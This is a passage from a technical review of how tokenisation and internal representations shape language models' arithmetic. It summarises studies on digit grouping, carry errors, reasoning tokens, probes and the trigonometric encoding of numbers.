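**Flags** are extra columns such as "adult: yes" or "age missing: yes". They work well for codes such as -999, as long as the program also leaves those codes out when it computes the mean and standard deviation. A flag gives the model some information it would otherwise have to learn, but only about constants that somebody thought of in advance.

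**Stating the mapping** means adding a line to the prompt such as "age code = 120 × (age - 38) / 13 + 500". The model can then work out that 315 stands for about 18. A simpler version lists the codes for important values, such as "18 years = 315". Neither version lets the model distinguish values that share a code.

Reddy and colleagues' results give some support to this last remedy. In their script test, naming the script did not help the models, but listing which digit each symbol stood for helped more than any other prompt change. But looking up a digit is easier than reversing a formula, so the list of landmarks seems safer. More explanation does not always help. Yan and colleagues found that stating the rules of addition in the prompt reduced performance by 29.49%.

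The simplest solution for ages is to leave them unrecoded. In cl100k_base, 18 and 315 each take one token. In Qwen, 18 takes two tokens and 315 takes three, so recoding makes the column longer as well as harder to recognise. MachineLearningLM was trained on columns centred near 500 and might handle raw ages less well, but a general model has not had that training.

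## Arithmetic errors and how far tokenisation explains them

Comparing or classifying numbers can work even when some detail is lost, but arithmetic requires every digit of the answer to be right. Language models have often failed at arithmetic with long numbers, and many researchers blame the tokeniser. They are probably right about some errors, particularly in models that put several digits in one token.

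### Grouping digits from the left or from the right

A three-digit tokeniser can group digits from the left, as OpenAI's tokenisers do, or from the right, as the commas do in 8,302,080. Here are both groupings for 8302080 + 3529456, the example in Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024).

| Number | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8302080 | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `302` `080` |
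| 3529456 | `352` `945` `6` | `3` `529` `456` |
| Sum: 11831536 | `118` `315` `36` | `11` `831` `536` |

When the tokeniser groups digits from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group may carry 1 to the group on its left.

When digits are grouped from the left, the last tokens give 0 + 6 = 6. The middle tokens give 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 and a carry of 1, and the first tokens give 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. This gives 1183, 153 and 6. But 1183 doesn't fit in one token, so its last digit moves into the second token, and the last digit of 153 moves into the third. The answer's tokens therefore no longer line up with those of the two numbers being added.

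This shift happens only when the answer has more digits than either operand. In 8302080 + 1529456 = 9831536, the answer has seven digits, as both operands do, so it splits in the same places, into `983` `153` `6`.

### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse tested whether this shift causes errors. They couldn't change OpenAI's tokeniser, so they wrote the numbers with commas, which forces the tokens to break at the places shown on the right of the table. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums with operands of seven to nine digits, and put eight solved examples in each prompt. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

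Commas also make a number look more familiar and add tokens, which might give the model more computation. To test whether either effect explained the gain, Singh and Strouse tried other separators, as in 8#302#080, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as with commas. When they put separators in the left-grouped places, as in 830,208,0, accuracy did not improve and often fell. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either. Most of the gain must therefore come from where the tokens break.

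The errors also fit this explanation. In a larger test without commas, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of the 400 sums whose answer was longer than both operands right, compared with about 94% of the other 900. In nearly every wrong answer to the 400 longer sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The answer's extra digit pushes this fourth digit out of the first token and into the second, as with the first 3 in 11831536.

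Misaligned operands seem to have caused much less trouble. In 600 of the other 900 sums, the operands had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up. GPT-3.5 made 56 errors across the 900 sums, so it must have got at least 90% of those 600 right.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits when prompted to. If the prompt's examples repeated the problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the problem had commas from the start.

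### Later models need the commas less

Buckley repeated the comma test in July 2024 with 300 sums per model, using random numbers from one million to just under one billion. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3 | 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 | 98 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 100 |
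| GPT-4o | 94 | 98.3 |

About half of such sums have an answer longer than both operands. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 50.3% is therefore about what we would expect if it still failed on nearly all of these longer-answer sums and solved nearly all the others. GPT-4o had largely overcome the problem, though its tokeniser also groups digits from the left. On numbers of 18 to 20 digits, adding commas raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 96.3%.

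Claude 3 Haiku scored 99% without commas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100%. Buckley credits these scores to grouping from the right, but the models also differ from Claude 2.1 in their training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of grouping.

More capable models also seem to cope better with unusual tokens in general. *Broken Tokens?*, a 2025 conference paper, tested models on text split into tokens at random, in ways unseen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance, and stronger models tended to keep more.

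### Training the same model with different tokens

Commercial models differ in much more than their tokenisers, so a cleaner test is to train copies of one model that differ only in how they split numbers. Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with small models and found that single-digit tokens gave the best results, especially on numbers longer than those in training. Two-digit and three-digit tokens did better in larger models than in small ones, but never outperformed single-digit tokens.

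*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the same three token sizes in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on about 8,000 to 524,000 sums or products with operands of up to ten digits. Models that started from random weights needed less data to reach a given accuracy with single-digit tokens. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a single-digit model has only ten number tokens to learn, so each appears far more often in its training data.

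Kreitner and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in multiplication accuracy in models with 117 million parameters. They trained each model on text and several number tasks at once, and reported these percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Single-digit tokens | Tokens of up to three digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction | 96.2 | 92.6 |
| Multiplication | 78.4 | 29.0 |
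| Division | 51.4 | 37.9 |

Part of the single-digit model's lead may come from extra computation. A language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, and the single-digit model wrote an average of 17.7 tokens per multiplication, compared with 10.3 for the other model.

Single-digit tokens help less when fine-tuning an existing model than when training one from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, the three token sizes gave similar results for addition. With all three sizes, including single digits, the fine-tuned models tended to ignore digits beyond the length they had seen in training, and one model got none of 5,000 longer sums exactly right.

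*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also examines how a new tokeniser affects language ability. It compares ordinary byte pair encoding (BPE) with three alternatives: transferring a model to a tokeniser with controlled digit groups, giving numbers a special encoding, and replacing tokens with single bytes. None of the three gave a better combination of arithmetic and language ability than BPE. A developer training a small model for arithmetic therefore has a good reason to use single digits, but the case for changing a general model's tokeniser is much weaker.

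### Sums of up to 100 digits

The most detailed study of addition errors is *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). They gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The two operands in each sum were random and had the same length. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any number in it was correct.

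The results, published in February 2026, cover models from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model that worked without code, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, as some models did better on certain lengths than on slightly shorter ones.

Bie and colleagues then looked for two kinds of error.

- **Misalignment**: the answer begins like the sum we would get after shifting one operand sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If we shift the first operand one place to the left, we get 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned. The test tries shifts of up to ten places in each direction and requires the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.
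- **Close carry error**: the first wrong digit is off by one because of a borderline carry. Either the column to its right adds up to 9 and the model carried anyway, or that column adds up to 10 and the model failed to carry. Answering 10 + 19 with 39 is an error of the first type, and answering 11 + 19 with 20 is one of the second.

The table shows what percentage of each model's errors fell into these two categories combined.

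| Model | Misalignment or close carry | Digits per token | Most common shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | Up to 3 | Varied more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long. This breakdown covers only the errors, so it doesn't show which model was most accurate.

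### Misalignment by whole tokens

In five of the six models, the most common shift was exactly the length of one full token. We would expect this if a model sometimes pairs a token with the neighbour of the correct one.

GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. A 99-digit number splits into 33 full tokens, but a 100-digit number has an extra token with a single digit. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell in the same three-digit cycle, while those of the three single-digit models did not.

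The shift that caused GPT-3.5's errors can't explain this cycle, because with random operands the share of answers with an extra digit is nearly the same, about 60%, at every length above a few digits. Bie and colleagues suggest that tokens of different lengths make misalignment worse. Padding each operand with leading zeros to a multiple of three digits would test this, since every token would then have three digits.

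Grouping doesn't explain all misalignment errors, because the single-digit models made more of them overall. These models have more tokens to align, 100 for a 100-digit number instead of 34. But all three come from Google, and the other three models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so differences in training could also be responsible.

Buckley listed Gemini 1.5 Pro as grouping digits in threes, but Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 uses single-digit tokens. If Gemini 1.5 Pro did too, regrouping can't explain its eight-point gain in Buckley's test. The commas may instead have made each digit's position easier to identify.

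### Carry errors as independent slips

A misalignment ruins most of the answer, but a close carry error usually changes only a few digits. Bie and colleagues therefore asked whether carry errors are independent. If they are, and the model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n close carries in a sum right with probability (1 - p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If the model gets each one wrong with probability p = 2%, it gets 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of such sums right. Here are the predictions for other lengths and error rates, counting only carry errors.

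| Chance of a slip | 25 digits (n = 5) | 50 digits (n = 10) | 75 digits (n = 15) | 100 digits (n = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 73.9% | 66.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 46.3% | 35.8% |

To get 99% of 100-digit sums right, a model can't slip more than about once in 2,000 close carries.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They had chosen p for each model to match its overall error rate, so total accuracy could not serve as a test, and they looked at where the first slip occurred. If slips are independent, the chance that the first slip follows exactly i correct close carries is p(1 - p)ⁱ. With p at 2%, the chance that the first slip comes at a given close carry falls only from 2% at the first to 1.5% at the fifteenth.

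The formula matched the errors of Gemma 3 27B well and those of the other models roughly. Several models made errors at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts, perhaps because the final digits depend on fewer earlier columns. The formula describes both models with single-digit tokens and models with three-digit tokens, so it provides no evidence that tokenisation causes these errors.

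### Looking one digit ahead

A more likely cause is the order in which models write digits. People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to compute any carries into that digit before writing the digits to its right.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead when adding. In 147 + 293, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, and a model that doesn't look that far has to guess.

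Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers and 87.8% when adding four. They assume that every possible column total is equally likely. With random digits, middle totals are more common, which lowers the figures to about 95% and 85%.

When tested on two operands without a solved example, Mistral-7B got the first digit right 94.0% of the time, Gemma-2-2B 92.2% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. All three use single-digit tokens. Gemma-2-9B did better than the rule allows, so it must sometimes have used information from digits further along.

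Tests of the difficult cases support this. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums like 246 + 155, where the tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, and 100 like 256 + 142, where the tens also add up to 9 but the units produce no carry. Mistral-7B answered 77% and 71% of them correctly, compared with at least 99% when one column was enough to determine the carry. Gemma-2-9B scored 94% and 80%. These are clear drops, but all four scores are above the roughly 50% that guessing the first digit would have given.

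They also tested the rule by intervening on Gemma-2-9B as it worked on 347 + 231. They replaced the activity of the neurons that handle the tens digit with their activity from 347 + 482, which needs a carry. The average probability of writing the correct first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of writing a digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. So the tens-digit neurons do pass on information about carries.

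Three-digit tokens don't remove the limit. Llama 3 writes 382 or 402 as one token, so it computes all three digits together. But in 111382 + 111634, the first token of the answer, `223`, depends on a carry that starts in the tens column of the second token. Both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 often got the last digit of the first token wrong in such sums.

With commas, GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors in Singh and Strouse's larger test. Limited lookahead could explain why 24 of them were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. It may also explain many of the close carry errors. When the digits in a column add to 9, the total is 9 or 10 depending on whether a carry arrives. But 5 + 5 makes 10 without a carry, so a model needs to look only one column ahead. Bie and colleagues didn't separate these cases, so we can't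 tell how many of the errors come from limited lookahead.

A model that writes out its working avoids this problem because it can start with the units. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model that wrote out its additions. They got 96.8% to 100% right on a set with long chains of carries, their best result on any set, but they still made more errors on longer numbers.

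### Multiplication, division and reasoning tokens

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025 on 500 problems per task. The numbers ranged from tiny decimals to nearly 10¹⁵ and often had many digits. Almost all the models could sort lists or find the largest number, with or without reasoning tokens (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer). Calculations were much harder without reasoning tokens. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers and, in the last column, the average number of tokens per multiplication.

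| Model and reasoning setting | Sorting | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal | 98.4 | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | 99.8 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, none | 99.6 | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, maximal | 99.6 | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B, none | 98.8 | 64.4 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 22 |
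| Qwen3 235B, maximal | 99.8 | 92.0 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 100.0 | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 99.8 | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 11,901 |

Kreitner and colleagues report that one hard calculation with reasoning takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used fewer, with 1,820 tokens per multiplication and 3,133 per division. GPT-5 used the most, an average of 28,086 tokens on powers and roots, but got only 46.8% of them exactly right.

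These errors are less surprising given how much work long multiplication involves. When two numbers are added, each column has two digits and perhaps a carry. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit products, 15 of which are added in the middle column. The choice of tokeniser can make the digits easier or harder to find, but it can't remove this work.

In August 2026, Ni measured how reasoning affected the accuracy of newer models on tasks from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, including arithmetic, comparison, format conversion and digit counting. The table gives percentages of exactly correct answers.

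| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

On the longer inputs, reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%. With reasoning, the model used about 21 times as many tokens (6,247 per request instead of 293). Accuracy rose by 28.7 points on arithmetic and other digit-by-digit procedures, and by 9.3 points on comparison, conversion and similar tasks. This difference makes sense if reasoning mainly gives the model room to carry out the steps of a calculation.

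Reasoning also seems to have lowered Gemini 3's accuracy on shorter inputs, but this could be a scoring error. Some of Ni's results on school-level word problems are hard to believe. Gemini 3 scored 26.4% with minimal reasoning, even though Ni notes that leading models exceed 95% on the benchmark these problems are based on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the standard version and 85.5% on a version with an added clause, which should be harder. The scoring program may not have recognised the format of some correct answers. If so, some of the scores in the table could be too low as well.

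### How much the tokeniser explains

The comma experiment changed how the digits were grouped and kept the model the same. GPT-5 allows the reverse comparison, because it uses the same tokeniser at every reasoning setting. Its accuracy on multiplication still rose from 14.2% to 97.8% when it could write out its working, so the way the digits were split did not prevent it from multiplying correctly under that condition.

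With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, models that use single-digit tokens also did about as badly at multiplication as models that use longer ones. The three single-digit models averaged 17.5% correct, and the four with longer tokens averaged 18.3%. Kreitner and colleagues list only the Gemini models as using single digits, but Dutulescu and colleagues confirm that Qwen3 does too. The models differ in many other ways, so the tokeniser may still have an effect, but these results make it unlikely that switching to single digits would fix the problem.

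The clearest demonstration for addition is *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026). An AI agent wrote new circuits directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, which use single-digit tokens. The circuits measure the length of each operand and use it to find the digits that belong in the same column. In all ten sessions, the modified model answered 3,000 test sums of 1 to 30 digits without an error. The original model and a version fine-tuned on the same practice material both became less accurate as the numbers grew.

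The tokeniser was the same throughout, so it can't have kept the original models from adding correctly. They had failed to learn a reliable method. The new circuits can still fail when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns add up to 9, because the carry then has to travel too far. Tests on random numbers rarely reveal this, since the chance of it happening in any five given columns is 1 in 100,000.

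Tokenisation therefore explains some errors much better than others.

| Kind of error | Evidence that tokenisation contributes | Evidence of another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fourth digit in GPT-3.5 | Moving the token breaks nearly removed it | Later models with the same grouping made it much less often |
| Misalignment in long sums | Shifts match the token length, and error rates follow a cycle of three | Single-digit models misalign more overall |
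| Carry errors | They often fall at token boundaries | They occur with single-digit tokens too |
| Wrong products | Small models learn faster with single digits | Reasoning fixes most of them in GPT-5 with the same tokens |

Ni goes further and attributes differences between GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, such as Claude's accuracy in comparing longer decimals, to their tokenisers. But the models also differ in training data, size and design, so comparing them provides much weaker evidence than the comma experiment.

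### Code tools and the newest models

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only model in their study whose accuracy didn't drop substantially as the numbers grew. It usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The few errors came from sums where it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

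Code makes the calculation exact, but the model can still set up the wrong calculation. If it reads a dose in milligrams as grams, the program will correctly multiply the wrong quantity. Ni recommends checking the equation before trusting the output.

Code can also make a model's own ability harder to measure. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code, but they couldn't check whether commercial services such as GPT-5 and Gemini used them anyway. They therefore treat those services' scores as upper limits on what the models can do unaided.

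The newest models make far fewer mistakes than those in most of these studies. In July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right in a baseline test with ten solved examples. This score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 14.2% in Kreitner and colleagues' test, because many of the products in that test were much longer.

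In November 2026, *Sketchpad* (2026) tested eleven models on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right. Its three errors were all among the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, an error rate of 7.5% at those lengths. The wrong answers were complete and looked like the correct ones, so a reader could only have spotted them by redoing the sums.

The only model to solve all 220 was a much smaller one, using a method that *Sketchpad* introduces, which breaks a calculation into small steps such as 5 + 6 with no incoming carry. There are few enough distinct steps to check them all, and if the model gets every one right, a longer number only adds repetitions. For everyday use, running code is just as reliable and takes much less effort.

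## How models represent a number's value internally

A token's index doesn't indicate the size of the number it represents, so a model that compares or adds numbers has to work out their values itself. Researchers look for these values in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Several open models reconstruct a number's digits and rough size, at least for numbers up to about 1,000. It is less clear how they use this information.

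### Probes and interventions

A **probe** is a small model trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations. For example, we could record a language model's activations for the numerals from 1 to 2,000, train a probe on 1,800 of them and test it on the other 200. If the probe predicts the values of those 200 well, the activations contain information about value.

The simplest probes are weighted sums of the activations. Yuchi and colleagues trained such probes to predict the logarithm of a number. In Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% in artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. For the number 570, that is an error of about 13 in the questions and 110 in the papers. Part of the precision in the artificial questions came from fitting one format. Probes trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

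A probe may find information that the model never uses. It can also find patterns that aren't there if it has too few examples. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe to 26 numbers, each represented by 4,096 activations. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but with so many activations to weight, it could have fitted almost any 26 values.

In an **intervention**, researchers change some activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose we copy the activations for the 7 in 7 + 8 into the same place in 5 + 8, and the answer changes from 13 to 15. The model must then be using something in those activations. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. But copying all the activations transfers everything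 they contain, so researchers try to change only the part they think encodes the value.

### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva tested whether models represent each decimal digit of a number separately. Their probes place the ten possible digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. For 375, the three probes should output angles of 108, 252 and 180 degrees.

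The probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Llama receives 375 as one token, so it must have learned which digits that token contains. In Mistral, 375 is three tokens and the probes read all three digits from the last one, so the model must have carried information about the earlier digits to that position.

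A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions identified the right number less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The result shows that this probe can't read the exact value from one angle, but the model could still represent the number's approximate size.

Levy and Geva also changed a layer of Llama as it completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the other two digits, and about half of all answers were close to it. Putting in a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. So the digit code affects the answer, but the model probably also uses other information, or had already passed some on before the layer they changed.

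### Adding by rotation

Numbers on a circle can also be added by adding their angles. If each number n is at an angle of 36n degrees, the positions repeat every 10 numbers. Then 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn of 360 plus 180. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15.

A network would store each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. These are (-0.309, -0.951) for 7 and (0.309, -0.951) for 8. Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

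- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b - sin a × sin b = -0.095 - 0.905 = -1
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = -0.294 + 0.294 = 0

The point (-1, 0) is at 180 degrees, which again gives 5.

But 5, 15, 25 and 95 all share this position on the circle, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the sum to choose the right ten. If it estimates that 7 + 8 is about 13, the nearest number ending in 5 is 15. Any estimate between 10 and 20 would give the same answer.

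Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both kinds of information in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe each number n from 0 to 99 by its position on a straight line and on four circles, where the positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this structure a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. Nine quantities describe n: n itself, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

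The largest circle gives a number's rough size. On it, 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 8 is at 28.8 degrees, and these angles add up to 54 degrees, the position of 15. The number 115 is also at 54 degrees, but it has a different position from 15 on the line.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it sums with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations with a reconstruction of the right number's. They then measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose.

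| What they put in | Rise in score at the best layer |
| --- | --- |
| The original activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix keeps about 86% of the effect, most of which comes from the circles. In GPT-J, attention copies both numbers to the equals sign, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the angles, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the two identities above.

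The helix describes only part of how models represent numbers. It worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the same size when the task was multiplying by 1.5. The pattern in GPT-J's activations also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They propose instead that models combine many rough rules, each carried out by individual neurons. In 226 - 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range.

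No such rule is enough by itself, but several together can favour one answer. The example below applies three such rules, two of them invented, to four possible answers.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 120 and 160 | Rules in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 138 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 159 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

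Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's performance on each arithmetic operation. They sorted 91% of these neurons by type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems to which that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

The model's mistakes seem to come from weak or unreliable rules rather than missing ones. Problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but the total push those neurons gave the right answer was slightly weaker.

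The helix and the rules may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 8 could be responding to the circle that repeats every 10, and one that promotes answers from 150 to 180 could be responding to the number's approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to GPT-J's important neurons as waves with the helix's periods, and this approximation recovered about 75% of the neurons' performance. The two groups still disagree about whether the result counts as an algorithm. Both would be partly right if the step that combines the angles were a collection of partial rules.

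### A compressed number line

On a logarithmic number line, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for such a line by reducing each model's activations to one dimension and comparing numbers near successive powers of ten. They estimated the factor by which the gap between powers grows at each step. This factor is 1 on a logarithmic line and 10 on a linear one. A factor below 1 means larger numbers are compressed even more than on a logarithmic line.

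One method picks the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other picks a direction that tracks the numbers' values.

| Model | Direction of greatest variation | Direction fitted to the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

Mistral's number line looks logarithmic with the first method but not with the second. The first method barely kept the numbers in order for Llama 3.1. In Pythia and Mistral, it ordered random strings of letters by length almost as well as it ordered numbers, so some of the apparent number line could reflect text length.

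Cacioli measured the distances between the full activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which avoided having to choose a direction. Logarithmic spacing, in which 1 and 2 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000, explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance at the best layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better than even spacing in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

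This finding is compatible with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), despite that paper's title. The paper's probes predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, so "linearly" means a straight-line relation to the logarithm.

Cacioli's test provides less evidence about digit codes. Size explained far more of the distances than the number of digits did, but this doesn't rule out a circular code for each digit. The test could hardly detect a code for the last digit, because 16 of the 17 tested numbers from 10 upwards end in zero.

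Models may also make little use of the logarithmic pattern. At layer 5 of Llama, pushing the activations along the direction for size changed comparisons about four times as much as pushing in random directions. Even so, the average change in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, pushing along the direction for size had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. Mistral showed the pattern too, yet it scored 50% when asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger, because it chose by position.

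The compression may occur because small numbers are more common in text, so a model gets more practice telling them apart. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers in web pages and found that the frequency of a number n is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. This finding fits the explanation, but testing the explanation would require training models on text with a different mix of numbers.

### How carries appear

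Most of these studies used numbers that fit in one token. When each digit is a separate token, a model has to work out the carry into each digit as it writes the answer.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles carries when adding three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. For each column, the carry potential is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on.

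In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry, the first digit of the answer is 6.

If the model's estimate is slightly off, errors should occur mostly when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern and estimated that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05 when the model adds three numbers and 0.25 when it adds five. Their formula then gives these chances of a carry error.

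| Carry potential | Adding three numbers | Adding five numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.51 | Almost 0% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 34% |
| 1.96 | 21% | 44% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 50% |

This could explain some of the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger models. If the next column is 5 + 5 and the digits after it are small, the carry potential is barely above 1, so a little noise could make the model miss the carry. It also fits the idea that models look only a short way ahead, because when adding three numbers, the third column to the right contributes at most 0.027, less than the noise.

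Probes on the last layer recovered the carry with 97% accuracy and the last digit of the column's total with 99%. Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers with probes. Combining the probe's column total with the true carry produced 96.0% correct digits, while combining the true total with the probe's carry produced 90.5%, so the carry is the less reliable part.

Their intervention is weaker evidence. They pushed last-layer activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2", and the answer changed from 4 to 5. Answers near a boundary changed after smaller pushes, as predicted. But the push changed the digit as well as the carry, so it may simply have made the model more likely to write 5.

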